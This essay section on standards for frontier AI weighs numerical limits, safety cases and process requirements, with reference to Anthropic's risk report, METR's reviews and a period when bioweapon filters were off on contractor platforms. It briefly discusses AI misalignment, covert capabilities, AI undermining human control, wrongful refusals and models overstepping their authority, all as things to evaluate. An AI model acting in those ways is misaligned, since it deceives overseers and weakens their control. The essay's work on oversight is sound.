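The 5G schedule allowed 56 months from the invitation to the finished specification. An AI company that replaced its leading model every three months would go through about 18 models in that time.

Evaluators are already falling behind. Anthropic's August risk report covered its models up to 15 July. METR's review of the report's misalignment section came out on 20 October, 97 days after that cutoff, and by then METR had published an evaluation of the newer Mythos 5.1.

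Much of the IMT schedule was spent on work that an AI process could finish before a model exists, such as agreeing requirements and recruiting evaluators. Testing itself can be short. The draft safeguard rule gives each expert team 40 hours, or one working week. Two specialists have to grade each of the 3,000 routine answers, which takes 100 hours in total, or 25 hours each for four people. Both tests would fit into the ten working days that METR had for Mythos 5.1 if the evaluators were ready on the first morning.

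A company-wide audit can't be shortened in the same way, but it doesn't need to be, because how a company makes decisions, secures its model weights and responds to incidents changes more slowly than its models do. An auditor could examine these once or twice a year, while the model tests run on a separate schedule.

Large developers could afford the evaluations. Three level-1 evaluations for each of four models a year would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, and $7.2 million is less than 1.5% of that. A small company with an unusually capable model might need a subsidy. Finding enough qualified evaluators may be harder than paying them.

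Requirements would also need to expire sooner. The ITU lets a proponent aim to meet an older version of its requirements if that version is still in force. For AI, that option should last months at most, since a test can become useless as soon as one model solves it.

### Safety cases

An alternative to a pass mark is a safety case, in which the developer makes a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough in a given setting. The argument begins with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can rest on a test, a calculation or a record. Reviewers then look for claims that the evidence doesn't support.

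Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator of each platform has to explain why that platform is safe, because no single list of rules suits them all.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the document that METR reviewed in October, works in much the same way. It supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight numbered claims, including these:

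- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

None of these would fit in a table of minimum values, and the last is a judgement about whether the argument is complete. A safety case can therefore cover good intentions and very rare disasters, for which it is hard to write measurable requirements. It also lets reviewers accept one claim and reject another. METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion while explaining that it agreed because the models were limited.

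Safety cases, however, have no obvious criterion for failure. A phrase in one, such as "somewhat likely", may mean 55% to one reader and 80% to another. The developer also writes the argument, chooses the evidence and usually believes the conclusion already. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

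Ajeya Cotra thinks people are discussing audits of safety claims before the science can support them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies don't yet make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This is a problem for safety cases and a bigger one for numerical limits, because nobody can write them without a settled method. She proposes publishing more of the evidence, because researchers can't develop standards from the private judgement of a few people. Anthropic's November redactions show that current practice is far from this level of openness.

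### What process requirements catch

Process requirements can catch failures that no model test would find, though they look unambitious beside a numerical limit. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms that contractors used to talk to and rate its models. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record-keeping, so nobody could have noticed the problem by reviewing the logs.

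An evaluator who attacked Anthropic's public products during those months would have found the filters working, because the failure was in a part of the company that the test didn't cover. A simple rule requiring the company to list every way of reaching a model, and to show that the safeguards run on each, could have exposed the failure. Anthropic found and disclosed the gap itself. When it reviewed the traffic, it traced most of the high-risk conversations to its own staff and to deliberate tests. The outcome could have been much worse if the contractors had been less careful or if one of them had had worse intentions.

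### Numbers where they work, argument elsewhere

These approaches can be combined. Aviation rules set a target for the aircraft and prescribe a process for its software, and a frontier AI standard could do something similar.

| Kind of rule | Where it fits | When the developer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Resistance to misuse, wrongful refusals, overstepping authority in routine tasks | The result is over the limit |
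| Safety case | Rare catastrophes, sabotage, good intentions | Outside reviewers find an essential claim unsupported |
| Process requirement | Safeguards on every route to a model, security, incident reports | A step is missing, or staff don't follow it |

The IMT rule against averaging should apply here too. A developer whose safeguards fail the expert test shouldn't be able to make up for it with a persuasive written argument. But a low failure rate in tests can be used as evidence in a safety case, where the developer has to explain why the rate should hold when the model isn't being tested.

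A hybrid also has weaknesses. Officials and journalists will look at the numbers because they are easy to compare, and may forget the rest. Developers will prefer to move awkward properties from the first row to the second, where failing is harder. The standards body would have to decide which row each property belongs in, and move properties from the second row to the first as measurement improves.

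It would also have to decide what happens when reviewers reject a safety case. METR's spring review shows why this is difficult, since the model was probably safe but the argument for its safety was poor. Refusing permission forever would be too harsh, while ignoring the review would make it pointless. The sensible middle course is to delay release, or restrict it to a small group of customers, until the developer supplies better evidence. In the case METR reviewed, better evidence arrived within months.

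### Would developers write the tests?

The companies that would have to pass an AI test have much of the knowledge needed to write a good one. Critics of an IMT-style process could reasonably expect those companies to send the most engineers to every meeting, argue for thresholds they already meet and present the result as an international standard. The 5G round gives this concern some support, because 3GPP's members helped write the targets and then met them.

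Developers need to take part because a test written without them may be impossible to run or trivially easy to pass. They also criticise each other, as Anthropic did within days of OpenAI's perplexity proposal. A developer has strong reason to expose a test that favours a rival's model but much less reason to object to one that is easy for every developer, so competition alone won't reliably catch weak tests.

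It would be better protection to give the jobs to different people. Developers could propose tests and comment in public on drafts, while people with no stake in the companies set the thresholds. Evaluators would write the secret questions. They would also choose their own measures, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, instead of confirming the ones a company prefers. The minutes should record who asked for each change to a threshold, so that anyone could see if a limit rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 at the request of the only company that had failed it.

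Developers would still have some influence, because an independent expert may hope to work for one later. Cooling-off periods help, but experts are scarce, and long periods would leave too few people to do the work. Even so, companies have more influence now than they could win in a standards committee, because under the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed, each company writes its own threshold and nobody else has to agree to it.
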